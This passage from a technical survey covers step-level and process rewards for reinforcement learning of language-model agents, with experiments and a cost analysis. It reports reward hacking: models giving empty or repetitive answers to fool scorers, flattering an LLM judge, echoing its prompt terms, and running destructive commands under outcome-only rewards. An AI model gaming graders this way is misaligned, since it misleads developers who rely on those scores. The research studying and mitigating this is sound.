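B also receives the outcome reward of 1 when it buys, so its total reward for that step is zero. The agent gets early credit for progress but cannot keep it as a substitute for success.

The theorem holds for any potential that depends only on the state, even a useless one, so it does not guarantee faster learning. Klassen points out that the state value of the best possible policy would be an ideal potential. If the potential in the shirt task is the agent's own state value $V$, the shaped reward for each step equals that step's advantage. A hand-written potential is therefore a programmer's guess at the value function, which a PRM is trained to estimate from data.

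### How clipping and normalisation break the guarantee

The rewards cancel only if every loss of potential counts in full. DARS breaks this condition by limiting each change, so its travel agent could gain reward by making a mistake and repairing it. Rewarding progress without penalizing setbacks is an extreme case of the same error, and it led the cyclist to ride in circles.

The theorem also assumes that training maximises the sum of the rewards. GRPO instead compares rewards within a group and divides by their standard deviation. This is harmless if the bonuses in each attempt add up to the same constant and the code normalises only the totals, because the constant cancels. It causes problems when attempts keep their partial credit, so that their bonuses can add up to different totals, or when the code normalises the rewards of single steps, because the bonuses cancel only when summed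 over the whole attempt.

If D keeps its half point, multiplied by a small weight $\beta$, the failed attempts C and D have rewards of 0 and $0.5\beta$. The mean and standard deviation are both $0.25\beta$, so GRPO gives C a value of −1 and D a value of +1. The weight cancels out, and a bonus of one thousandth of a point moves the policy as strongly as a bonus of ten points. Every action in D gets +1, including the choice of the wrong size.

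*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how a small rule-based reward can badly damage training. An ALFWorld agent predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location, and code checked the prediction. The step reward was 0.1 times the change in accuracy, so it could add at most 0.1 to an attempt's total reward, compared with 10 for finishing the task. But the training code normalised each step's reward against all the steps in the group, up to about 200. When every attempt in a group failed, tiny differences in step reward could produce training values of 7 to 9 in either direction. The final success rate was 0% or 1% whether the multiplier was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1.

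When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agent did about as well as one trained without the prediction reward. This is strong evidence that normalisation caused the collapse. The theorem of Ng and colleagues would not have covered this reward anyway, because the reward's potential depended on the agent's own predictions as well as on the state.

### When a dense reward can help GRPO

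Li and Shi work out when a dense reward can help, starting from the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Let $O$ be the outcome of an attempt and $\Phi$ its total score from the rules, which here need not return to zero at the end. The combined reward is $R = O + \beta\Phi$, and its variance within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

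If a group contains only C and D, both outcomes are 0, so the outcome variance and the covariance are 0 as well. The progress scores are 0 for C, which never found the right item, and 0.5 for D. Their mean is 0.25 and their variance is

$$\frac{(0-0.25)^2 + (0.5-0.25)^2}{2} = 0.0625.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the whole variance of 0.0625 comes from the progress score, and GRPO can now tell the two failures apart.

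In the full group of four, the outcome already separates A and B from C and D, with a variance of 0.25. The progress scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, and adding them to the outcomes raises the variance to about 0.80. After normalisation, A and B get +0.98 each, C gets −1.26 and D gets −0.70. The progress scores change little here, except that D gets a smaller penalty than C.

Exact shaping would remove this effect. If D lost its half point at the purchase, C and D would both total 0 and the progress variance would vanish. Because the attempt totals would then add no new information, a developer who wants to keep the guarantee has to give credit to individual steps.

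The score must vary between attempts and favour those closer to success. Variance alone is not enough, because adding a random number to each attempt would also create it, and Wang's prediction reward created plenty. A negative covariance between the score and success is a warning sign, because it means successful attempts tend to score worse on the rules than failed ones.

### Penalising forbidden actions

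Li and Shi argue that code is usually better at detecting bad actions than detecting progress. A program can easily detect that an agent phoned a customer outside business hours, but it can rarely determine whether a conversation is going well. Bad actions also create variance early in training, because some attempts in a group include them and others don't.

Their interest is practical, as Li works for Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls and deal with customer service for users. Such an agent must follow rules that don't affect whether it gets the result, so an outcome reward cannot teach them. The reward may even encourage the agent to break these rules when a shortcut works.

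In RLVP (Li and Shi), a program checks each action and the state before it. The program gives a penalty of $-\lambda$ to an action that breaks a rule and a credit of $+\beta$ to one that meets a pending requirement. RLVP normalises the outcome rewards and the rule rewards separately before adding them. It also includes a few scripted demonstrations of the permitted behaviour and phases out the rule rewards once the agent complies.

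The first tests of RLVP used small system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that has just been refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with RLVP followed the rules in almost every attempt, and their success rate stayed high. They also took about as many actions as before, so they had not complied simply by doing less.

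A harder test used TerminalBench, in which an agent carries out tasks by running shell commands on a real file system. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a directory or a database. The agent was a 4B Qwen3 model, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

| Measure | Outcome only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |
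| Success rate | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |

The fall in violations is about eight times its standard error. The difference in success rates is well within the variation between runs, but both rates are too low to show whether the penalty would hold back an agent that was good at the tasks. The agent also took more productive actions, so it did not reduce violations simply by doing less, though the extra actions did not lead to more solved tasks.

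None of these experiments involved a phone call. Li and Shi describe the tasks as proxies and expect the mechanism, but not the numbers, to carry over to real calls. A company that already runs such agents would be well placed to test this.

### Why a penalty alone teaches inaction

An agent that receives only penalties can score at most zero, which it can always get by doing nothing. In the shirt task, an agent that only loses points for choosing a wrong size will learn not to choose a size. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They tested it by training a 30B model to prove theorems with a penalty for each invalid proof step and no other reward. The model's success rate collapsed to almost zero in all three runs.

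The first of their four design rules is to penalise a specific action, never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.

The outcome reward must also remain the main reason to act, and merely including it may not ensure this for a weak agent. Suppose an untrained shopping agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, earning 1 point each time, and chooses a wrong size in 50%, losing 0.2 points each time. If the two rewards are added, an attempt earns 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 points on average, which is worse than the 0 points for doing nothing. The developer would have to lower the penalty or get the agent to succeed more often before applying it.

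A third requirement is to pair each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative. If buying without checking the size loses points, checking the size should earn some, so that the agent learns what to do as well as what to avoid. Removing the credit made learning slower and less stable. In the theorem-proving test, three runs used both the penalty and the credit but still had no outcome reward. Two collapsed and the third reached a perfect score.

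Finally, the agent must be able to discover the permitted action, and the check must be hard to game. Li and Shi built a task in which writing to a protected file appeared to work but did nothing unless the agent had first read an access list and requested permission. The untrained agent never read the list, even when its prompt contained the rule, so it never earned the reward for doing so. Its success rate ended at zero whether it was trained on outcomes, with DAPO or with rule rewards. A single scripted demonstration was enough to raise it to 100% on new versions of the task. Li and Shi also reject a learned judge of compliance because the agent can learn to fool it.

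### Rewarding progress when the agent can reach it

Theorem proving suits progress rewards because a program can measure exactly how much work remains. Li and Shi used algebra problems from miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics. The agent writes one proof step at a time, and the proof checker Lean counts the remaining goals. The agent receives a reward each time the count falls. Li and Shi call this reward a potential, but they describe no matching penalty when the count rises, so it is not strictly potential-based shaping.

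The table gives the number of training iterations before the success rate reached 0.9, averaged over stable runs. Muon and AdamW are methods of updating a model's parameters.

| Model and reward | Update method | Iterations to 0.9 | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, outcome only | Muon | 7.0 ± 0.7 | 1 of 5 |
| 4B, progress reward | Muon | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 0 of 5 |
| 30B, outcome only | Muon | 8.5 ± 0.5 | 3 of 5 |
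| 30B, outcome only | AdamW | 19.2 ± 1.9 | 0 of 5 |
| 30B, progress reward | Muon | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 0 of 5 |

With the same update method, the agent learned about 1.6 times as fast with the progress reward, and none of those runs broke down. The stable outcome-only runs still produced provers with almost the same final success. Repeated runs were needed because single runs gave conflicting results. In an earlier single-run trial, learning appeared to be 2.4 times as fast with the progress reward, but the outcome-only agent did better when Li and Shi ran the same configuration again.

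Software repair gave the opposite result. The natural measure of progress is the share of previously failing tests that the agent's patch makes pass. Of 48 SWE-bench bugs, two-thirds had only one failing test, so the share could only be 0 or 1 and added no information beyond the outcome. In 156 attempts at the remaining bugs, a 30B model never got any of these tests to pass, so the progress measure had zero variance and provided no training signal.

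This failure is due as much to the agent as to the reward. A stronger coding agent, such as Orchard's, would presumably pass some tests and fail others on bugs that have several tests. Bugs with only one test would still give no partial credit, however strong the agent. Li and Shi recommend measuring the variance on a few attempts before training, which would have revealed both problems.

Rules that score an agent's actions can provide a training signal even when no test passes. In another software experiment, an 8B agent earned points for running tests and editing files, and lost points for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested. Its productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, while an agent rewarded only for outcomes stayed at 1.5. Part of this increase is unsurprising, since the rules rewarded those actions directly. Penalised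 actions also became rarer, but neither agent fixed any bugs.

### Using a learned scorer only when every attempt fails

A PRM might be able to tell failed attempts apart when code cannot. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) combines code-based checks with a PRM. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the outcomes alone. When every answer is wrong, training uses the PRM's step scores instead. Each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and the code normalises these sums across the group. When every answer is right, the PRM stays off because the problem is already solved.

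In the shirt task, the PRM would stay off for the full group of four but turn on for a group like C and D. Such groups are common in mathematics, where Agrawal and colleagues tested the method. Before training, a 1.5B model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset. One pass of GRPO reduced that share only to 39.9%.

The table averages accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5B model.

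| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| PRM step scores in every group | 21.7 |
| PRM step scores only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |
| One combined PRM score per answer, in every group | 10.0 |
| One combined PRM score per answer, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |

Using the PRM on every group produced a worse model than GRPO, while using it only on failed groups produced a better one. This held for both ways of using the scores, which is good evidence for the restriction. The size of the gain over GRPO is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model, but these appear to be averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. For the 7B model, solving one more of the 30 AIME problems counts as a 50% gain, and average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

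VeriGate's normalisation keeps the update the same even if the PRM's scores all double or shrink to a hundredth, the property that Wang found so harmful. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as protection against reward hacking, because the model gains nothing by raising all its scores equally. But it also prevents a developer from making an unreliable PRM safer by giving its scores less weight. VeriGate has been tested only on mathematics, so whether it helps agents is unknown. In principle, the same restriction could apply to a rule-based progress score.

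### What rules cannot cover

Writing rules for good step rewards takes effort and knowledge of the task. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list this effort as the main drawback of dense rewards and warn that each added reward gives the agent something new to exploit. The effort can be modest where each tool is labelled as observing, changing, checking or finishing something, though buttons on ordinary websites rarely have such labels. In the file tasks, Li and Shi replaced all their hand-written rules with three general ones based on these labels and the environment's error codes, and the agent learned almost as efficiently.

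Code can check whether an action is permitted much more easily than whether it is what the user wants. On airline tasks from τ-bench, Li and Shi tried general rules about the order of actions, such as confirming before making a change. The agent learned to avoid risky calls, and its performance collapsed. Rules drawn from the airline's policy, such as not modifying a basic-economy booking, worked better but did not beat the outcome reward. Over 20 iterations, the average training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy rules and from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone. The agent still had difficulty choosing the change the customer wanted, and a rule that could check this would have to contain the answer to the task.

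A badly chosen proxy can also limit an agent that has already learned the task. Reading before writing is useful early in training, but an agent that keeps earning points for it may read files it doesn't need. Li and Shi found that general rewards of this kind limited performance once the agent had mastered the task. Phasing the rewards out helped in the file tasks but was unnecessary in theorem proving, where the reward measured progress towards the goal itself.

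Subgoals can impose a similar limit when they describe only one way to succeed. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that can build a bridge from wood and iron or from wood and grass. If the rules reward only the iron route, the agent will learn to fetch iron even when grass is much closer. They prove that the best policy learned by rewarding every valid plan is at least as good as one learned from any single plan. Their program finds these plans automatically, but someone must first describe what each action requires and changes, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

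## How step rewards are exploited during training

A developer can read a rule and look for what it leaves out, but the errors of a learned scorer are much harder to find by inspection. The agent still tends to learn to exploit them, because training makes high-scoring actions more likely even when the scores are wrong.

### Why optimisation finds a scorer's errors

Suppose a scorer rates the items on the shirt shop's results page. The true action values are 0.8 for the right item and 0.4 for a wrong one, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the page lists the right item and one wrong item, the wrong one gets the higher score about 3% of the time. With 63 wrong items alongside the right one, a wrong item gets the top score about 38% of the time, because there are more scores that can be wrong, even though the scorer is just as accurate.

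Scoring more steps has a similar effect. If 1% of steps get an undeserved high score, a 20-step attempt has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a group of eight such attempts has an 80% chance. An outcome model with the same error rate would score only the eight finished attempts, so a group would have an 8% chance of containing such an error.

As with judges, random scoring errors largely cancel over many updates, but repeated ones do not. The agent also drifts into states that were rare in the scorer's training data.

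Choudhury observed this exploitation in ALFWorld with a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts. The agent's success rate peaked at 82%, then fell to 70% after about 400 training steps. The PRM's average score on validation data kept rising throughout. If the test used about 135 games, as the main results did, the agent succeeded in about 16 fewer games, a drop of slightly more than twice its standard error.

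Choudhury suggests that reward hacking may occur because the agent drifts too far from the policy that supplied the PRM's data, or because the PRM has too little data. The test was meant to control for the first cause and examine the second by comparing PRMs trained on 10,000 and 70,000 attempts. However, the published hacking curve covers only the PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, so it doesn't show how much the additional data would help.

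Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would reveal the problem, but all their scores kept rising too. This is unsurprising if they all learned from attempts by the same policy, because they would then be unfamiliar with the same states. Choudhury knew of no reliable way to detect the problem without measuring the true success rate. That is easy in ALFWorld, where a program checks the result, but expensive for an agent that makes phone calls.

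Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that unfamiliar data matters. They trained mathematics models using a reward model that scores whole answers and had learned from problems with easily checked answers. When they trained a model on similar problems, its accuracy on a separate MATH test rose to about 80% and stayed there. When they trained one on problems whose answers were hard to check, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 training steps, while accuracy on the same test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

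### Wider searches can do worse

A search can exploit a scorer's errors without any training. In the beam searches of Xi and colleagues, the agent stays the same and the scores only decide which partial attempts continue. These are the success rates of the 0.5B agent on WebShop, in percent:

| Scorer | 2×2 beam | 4×4 beam | 8×8 beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Value-only model | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
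| AgentPRM | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |

The outcome model's fall from 19.5% to 8.0% is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, with 100 tasks. Without search, agents of the same size solved 30.5% after training on example attempts and 39.0% after training on their own successful ones. Searches with the outcome model did worse than both. AgentPRM's results show that wider beams produced better actions, but the outcome model, which had learned only from finished attempts, failed to select them.

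Xi and colleagues suggest that false positives or reward hacking may explain why the other scorers also levelled off or got worse in best-of-N selection, but they did not test either explanation.

### Why adding up step scores is risky

Reinforcement learning usually values an action by adding up the rewards that follow it. This works when each reward is a separate gain, but a PRM's score may already include expected future reward. In the shirt example, the true action values sum to 4.4 for attempt A and 3.4 for attempt B, because A's detour adds two more scores. An agent trained on these sums could gain a full point each time it opened a wrong item and went back. Choudhury's method avoids this by training each action on its own score, and iStar also leaves out later steps' scores.

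In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show that adding step scores can also cause trouble when the scores mark steps as right or wrong. They trained a PRM on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used it to train mathematics models. The table shows a wrong solution from one of their training runs. The first three steps describe a plan, and the other six carry it out.

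| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores from this step on | Minimum-form value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summed step rewards strongly reward planning and penalise attempts to solve the problem. A model trained this way learns to write plans and then stop. Longer answers make this worse, because the possible size of a sum grows with the number of steps.

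Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return for step $t$ of an $n$-step answer is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, and later steps get nothing. In practice, they use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight before adding the scores up as usual:

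$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

Low scores get large weights, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. The last column of the table uses $T = 1$, but the experiments used $T = 0.1$. All nine steps now have negative values, and the lowest is at step 5, the first mistake.

When step scores were summed, training of a 7B mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30 over five benchmarks, compared with 39.5 before training. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best checkpoint from this run did about as well as a model trained on final answers alone. Cheng and colleagues report averages of 49.3 for the PRM-trained model and 48.3 for the other, but the five scores they print for the PRM-trained model also average 48.3. Models trained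 with the PRM needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on a MATH test.

Summing step rewards does not always make training collapse. *Logs of PURE*, the training logs named after the method, includes a run that summed step rewards, stayed stable and reached 51.2. That run also used the correct answers to all 8,000 training problems, whereas the collapsed run that combined step and outcome rewards had answers to only 800. The more frequent outcome rewards apparently compensated for the flaw in summing.

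The minimum is a natural choice in mathematics, where one wrong step usually spoils the solution. It suits agents less well because they can often recover from a mistake. With exact action values, the minimum in attempt B falls on the first search, so choosing M gets a return of zero. Choosing L in attempt D also gets zero because its score is zero. The method would need scores that distinguish good steps from bad ones, such as advantages, and even then the recovery from the wrong click in attempt A would not be rewarded.

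### Empty answers and DeepSeek's verdict on PRMs

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the model trained only on PRM scores began to give empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday." Its process reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply. The PRM reads from left to right, so it can give a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used PRM scores alone.

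Changing the baseline subtracted from the scores led to another exploit. One version penalised answers with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole answer into a single step, which defeats the purpose of a PRM. The cause was how the training code used the scores.

These results partly support an earlier conclusion by DeepSeek, the Chinese company that trained its R1 reasoning model mainly with rewards for correct answers. Its January 2025 report on R1 listed PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and, according to Li and Shi, described them as "inevitably" hackable.

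Later work shows that a scorer can be useful even if a model trained against it for long enough would exploit it. Choudhury's agent improved greatly when trained against PRMs alone, with a new PRM in each round. iStar improved on outcome rewards by combining them with step scores. Cheng and colleagues got a stable run by adding correct answers for a tenth of their problems. The PRM still scored every answer, but an empty one could no longer earn the reward for being correct.

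That run averaged 53.3, about five points above training on either reward alone. Most of the lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the model solved nine more problems if the set has 40, as the percentages suggest. In the logs, runs with 80, 800 and 8,000 correct answers averaged 48.3, 53.3 and 50.9, so a tenth is not clearly the best share. Combining the rewards also gave the best average with two other models, by two to three points.

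### Agents exploit rules too

Li and Shi found that rewards for general good habits can hold an agent back once it has mastered the task. In their file tasks, agents that kept receiving these rewards drifted towards longer, overly careful attempts.

Their theorem-proving experiments show that an exploitable rule does not always ruin training. They tested five step signals on a 30B model, wrote down in advance the easiest way to game each one, and trained three times with each. One signal gave credit for any valid proof step, so a model could earn it with valid steps that lead nowhere, but the success rate stayed well above zero in all three runs. The most consistent signal rewarded progress only in attempts that eventually succeeded. A model therefore gains nothing from progress that doesn't lead to a proof, but it also gets no training signal when every attempt fails.

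Even a check of the final answer can be exploited. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run that combined PRM scores with an answer checker. At training step 361, the checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive answers, and by step 365 accuracy had dropped sharply. Withholding the reward when a program detected repetition helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

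### A learned judge of compliance

Li and Shi also tested whether a model could judge its own compliance with rules. On customer-service tasks, they trained a 1.7B model with penalties from either fixed code or a judge based on the same model. One version of the judge changed as the agent learned, and the other stayed frozen.

| Source of penalties | Violations per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
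| Fixed code | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 33% ± 47 |
| Judge that changes with the agent | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0% |
| Frozen judge | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0% |

The judge caught every violation that the code caught, and 94% of the actions it flagged were real violations. Li and Shi attribute its failure to the other 6%. The frozen judge's failure rules out a changing judge as the cause, but they did not test whether the fixed code would also fail with false alarms added at the same rate. The code's own results also varied greatly, with a mean and spread that match one run with complete success and two with none. None of the runs had an outcome reward, and its absence made training more fragile, as it does when other penalties are used alone.

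A second test used airline tasks, where the hard part is understanding what the customer wants. The judge predicted which attempts would fail better than the rules did, with an F1 of 0.63 against 0.23. But when Li and Shi used its judgments as the training reward, the agent's success rate fell from about 1% to zero, whereas training on outcomes had worked. They conclude that the agent games a learned judge, but the reported results show only that training failed. To demonstrate gaming, they would need to show that the judge's scores rose while the agent's true performance did not.

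Each of these exploits depends on the weaknesses of a particular scorer or rule. Training might also teach a model a more general habit of seeking its grader's approval, but neither Li and Shi nor Cheng and colleagues tested for this.

### Retraining the scorer and limiting drift

One remedy is to retrain the PRM on the agent's latest attempts. If the agent has learned to exploit an overrated action, its new attempts will contain that action more often, and their outcomes can correct the score. In Choudhury's experiment, success levelled off within each round and rose again after the PRM was updated. This is reasonable evidence for retraining, although each round also restarted training from a new reference policy. iStar updates its PRM continually, alongside the agent. Retraining requires new outcome rewards or other labels, and it corrects only the errors they reveal.

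Another remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the policy that supplied the scorer's data. Suppose that policy takes a useless action 1% of the time, and the scorer wrongly gives this action a score of 1 and every alternative 0.5. Under Choudhury's policy update formula, a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.2$ limits the action's new probability to 11%, while a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ lets it rise to 99.6%.

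If the developer then makes the new policy the reference but keeps the faulty scorer, the limit soon fails. At $\beta = 0.2$, the useless action reaches 60% after the second round and 95% after the third. A developer who keeps updating the reference therefore needs to improve the scorer as well.

There is little direct experimental evidence that this penalty protects against hacking. Choudhury explains why it should help but does not compare different strengths. Cheng and colleagues included a small penalty, and their PRM-only runs still ended in reward hacking. A stronger penalty might have delayed the hacking but would also have slowed useful changes.

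### Anchoring a learned score with a rule

A rule can limit how much a learned score influences the ranking of answers. Tao and colleagues do this in a method called HERO. Their rule first marks each answer as right or wrong. The code then rescales the reward model's scores to a number $u$ between 0 and 1, separately for the two sets, and computes the reward

$$\hat r = \begin{cases}-\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rule rejects the answer},\\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it accepts the answer}.\end{cases}$$

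With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rewards range from −0.05 to 0.05 for rejected answers and from 0.95 to 1.05 for accepted ones, so even a rejected answer that the reward model scores highly ranks below every accepted one.

Tao and colleagues trained a 4B model on problems with easily checked answers. These are its average accuracies in percent:

| Training reward | Tests with easily checked answers | Tests with hard-to-check answers |
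|---|---|---|
| Learned score only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Rule only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

The separate bands seem to matter. On one of the hard-to-check tests, HERO reached 73.2%, while adding the two rewards, with any of three weights, gave 60.2% to 61.4%, about the same as the rule alone (61.0%). HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the learned scores vary widely, but it still reached 69.4% without this weighting. A reward model ten times as large brought no clear improvement.

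HERO depends on the rule being right. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the best rule that Tao and colleagues tested accepted no wrong answers but rejected about a third of the correct ones. The bands also give less protection when every answer in a group is wrong. GRPO's usual normalisation then enlarges the small differences among scores between −0.05 and 0.05, so the learned score alone determines the update. HERO has been tested on whole mathematics answers, not on an agent's steps.

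*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines a judge with rules in an agent setting. It trains a model to simulate environments by predicting, for example, what a terminal would print after a command. A judge rates each prediction on five criteria, for a total of 5 to 25 points. For some of the data, code also checks the prediction and gives either 0 or 25. The training reward combines the judge and the code in a ratio of 9 to 1.

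During training, the model learned to praise its own work in its predictions, for example by stating that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. It also repeated terms from the judge's prompt that led to higher ratings. Besides the rule-based checks, the team told the judge to require an exact match where the correct output was fixed, and removed the model's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction. The team considers all three measures effective but does not report how much each one helped.

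A fixed mixture is a weaker safeguard than HERO's bands. If the ratio of 9 to 1 means that the judge counts for 90% of a prediction's reward and the code for 10%, passing the code's check is worth 2.5 points out of 25. Flattery that raises the judge's rating of a wrong prediction by three points is enough to offset failing the check.

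## Costs and direct comparisons

Using a judge and rules together, as the Qwen team did, takes the resources needed for both. The memory-managing agent in *All-in-One Memory* (2026) also needs a trained scorer. Fixed rules score each of the agent's steps, a reward model learns to reproduce those scores, and a reasoning model then scores the steps again for qualities that the rules miss. A learned scorer can therefore add to the resources that rules and judges require.

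### What each method consumes

Running the agent usually takes the most resources. Choudhury's AgentPRM needs at least 10,000 attempts per round, and Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM needs 16 attempts per training task. InversePRM also needs 10,000 demonstrations from a stronger agent. iStar and GiGPO use only the attempts that GRPO would make anyway.

Sampling continuations from every step takes many more runs and requires an environment that a program can reset. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rules this out for robots because nobody can reset them at will. Oh et al. give sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions an agent cannot undo.

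A learned scorer also takes up memory. A frozen 7B model needs about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. iStar trains its PRM alongside the agent, and a common training set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, or 112 GB for a 7B model. Scoring a text takes less compute than writing it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a reward model can score a finished text in a single pass, although scoring the steps within it may take several.

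A judge that writes out its verdicts takes longer to run. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges on science questions. An 8B model that wrote its verdicts used 24.98 hours of judging time, while a small trained classifier on top of a 1.7B model used 2.33 hours. The classifier needed 500 answers labelled by GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43, and the model trained with it scored higher (0.643 against 0.594). Total training time fell by a smaller percentage than judging time because generating answers and updating the model took as long as before.

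### A cost sheet for 1,000 tasks

The following estimate compares these costs for 1,000 tasks, under these assumptions:

- Every attempt has exactly 10 steps, and the environment takes one second per step.
- The agent writes 300 tokens per step, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, including the environment's reply.
- A judge of single steps reads the record so far and writes 200 tokens.
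- A judge of whole attempts reads the record once and writes 500 tokens.
- A rule check takes one millisecond.

Continuations start after each of the first nine steps, because the tenth ends the attempt. Running sixteen continuations from each point adds 16 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 720 steps per task.

| Work | Amount | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 whole attempts per task | 160,000 agent steps | 48 million written | 44 hours in the environment |
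| 16 continuations per step, for one attempt per task | 720,000 agent steps | 216 million written | 200 hours in the environment |
| One judge call per step, for all 16 attempts | 160,000 calls | 880 million read, 32 million written | depends on the judge |
| One judge call per attempt, for all 16 attempts | 16,000 calls | 160 million read, 8 million written | depends on the judge |
| One rule check per step, for all 16 attempts | 160,000 checks | none | 160 seconds of processor time |

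Continuations for a single attempt per task take 4.5 times as many agent steps as 16 whole attempts. Scoring all 16 attempts this way during training would take 11.5 million extra steps. Running many copies of the environment in parallel shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

The gaps widen for longer tasks. Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles both the length of whole attempts and the amount of text read by a judge of whole attempts. The total length of the continuations grows by a factor of about 4.2. The text read by a judge of single steps grows by a factor of about 3.8, although storing the part of the record already processed can avoid much of that reading.

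Rule checks take little computing and human time only if the code is simple and quick to write. If each check runs 30 seconds of software tests, 160,000 checks take about 1,333 processor-hours. If someone spends ten minutes listing the correct tool calls for each task, 1,000 tasks take about 167 hours of human work. General rules, such as a penalty for repeating a failed command, have to be written only once.

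### Dense rewards at equal compute

Most papers compare training methods after the same number of updates, which hides differences in the tokens and time each update takes. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares methods at equal numbers of generated tokens and at equal training time. The researchers did 1,668 training runs on mathematics problems with six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and fixed their hypotheses and main tests before each study. They tested dense rewards on four of the models.

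Their main dense reward uses Monte Carlo estimates. The training code cuts each answer at five positions, samples four continuations from each cut, and credits each of the six segments with the change in the continuations' success rate. It adds this credit to the GRPO value of the whole answer.

The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With $n$ equal segments and $k$ continuations from each cut, the continuations contain about $k(n-1)/2$ times as much text as the original answer. For $n = 6$ and $k = 4$, that is ten times as much, or 10/11 (about 91%) of the total.

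With a 1.5B model and a budget of 12.25 million tokens, the dense reward allowed 50 updates and the outcome reward 584. The dense reward led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates but trailed by 14.3 points at equal tokens. At equal training time, it trailed by 7.8 points, and it trailed in all twelve seeds of a repeat study. The gap is smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens because the code never trains on the continuations, and generating text in large batches is faster than training on it.

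The deficit at equal tokens also appeared on the three other models, at 8 to 10 points, but its size depended on the set-up. The 1.5B model had a limit of 380 tokens per answer, which cut off 73% of its first answers, so it spent part of its training learning to finish in time, with only fifty updates to do so. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit was 6.6 points.

Using fewer continuations reduced the loss, as the twelve-seed repeat shows. The last two columns give the percentage-point difference in accuracy from GRPO with outcome rewards.

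| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 0% | 599 | – | – |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

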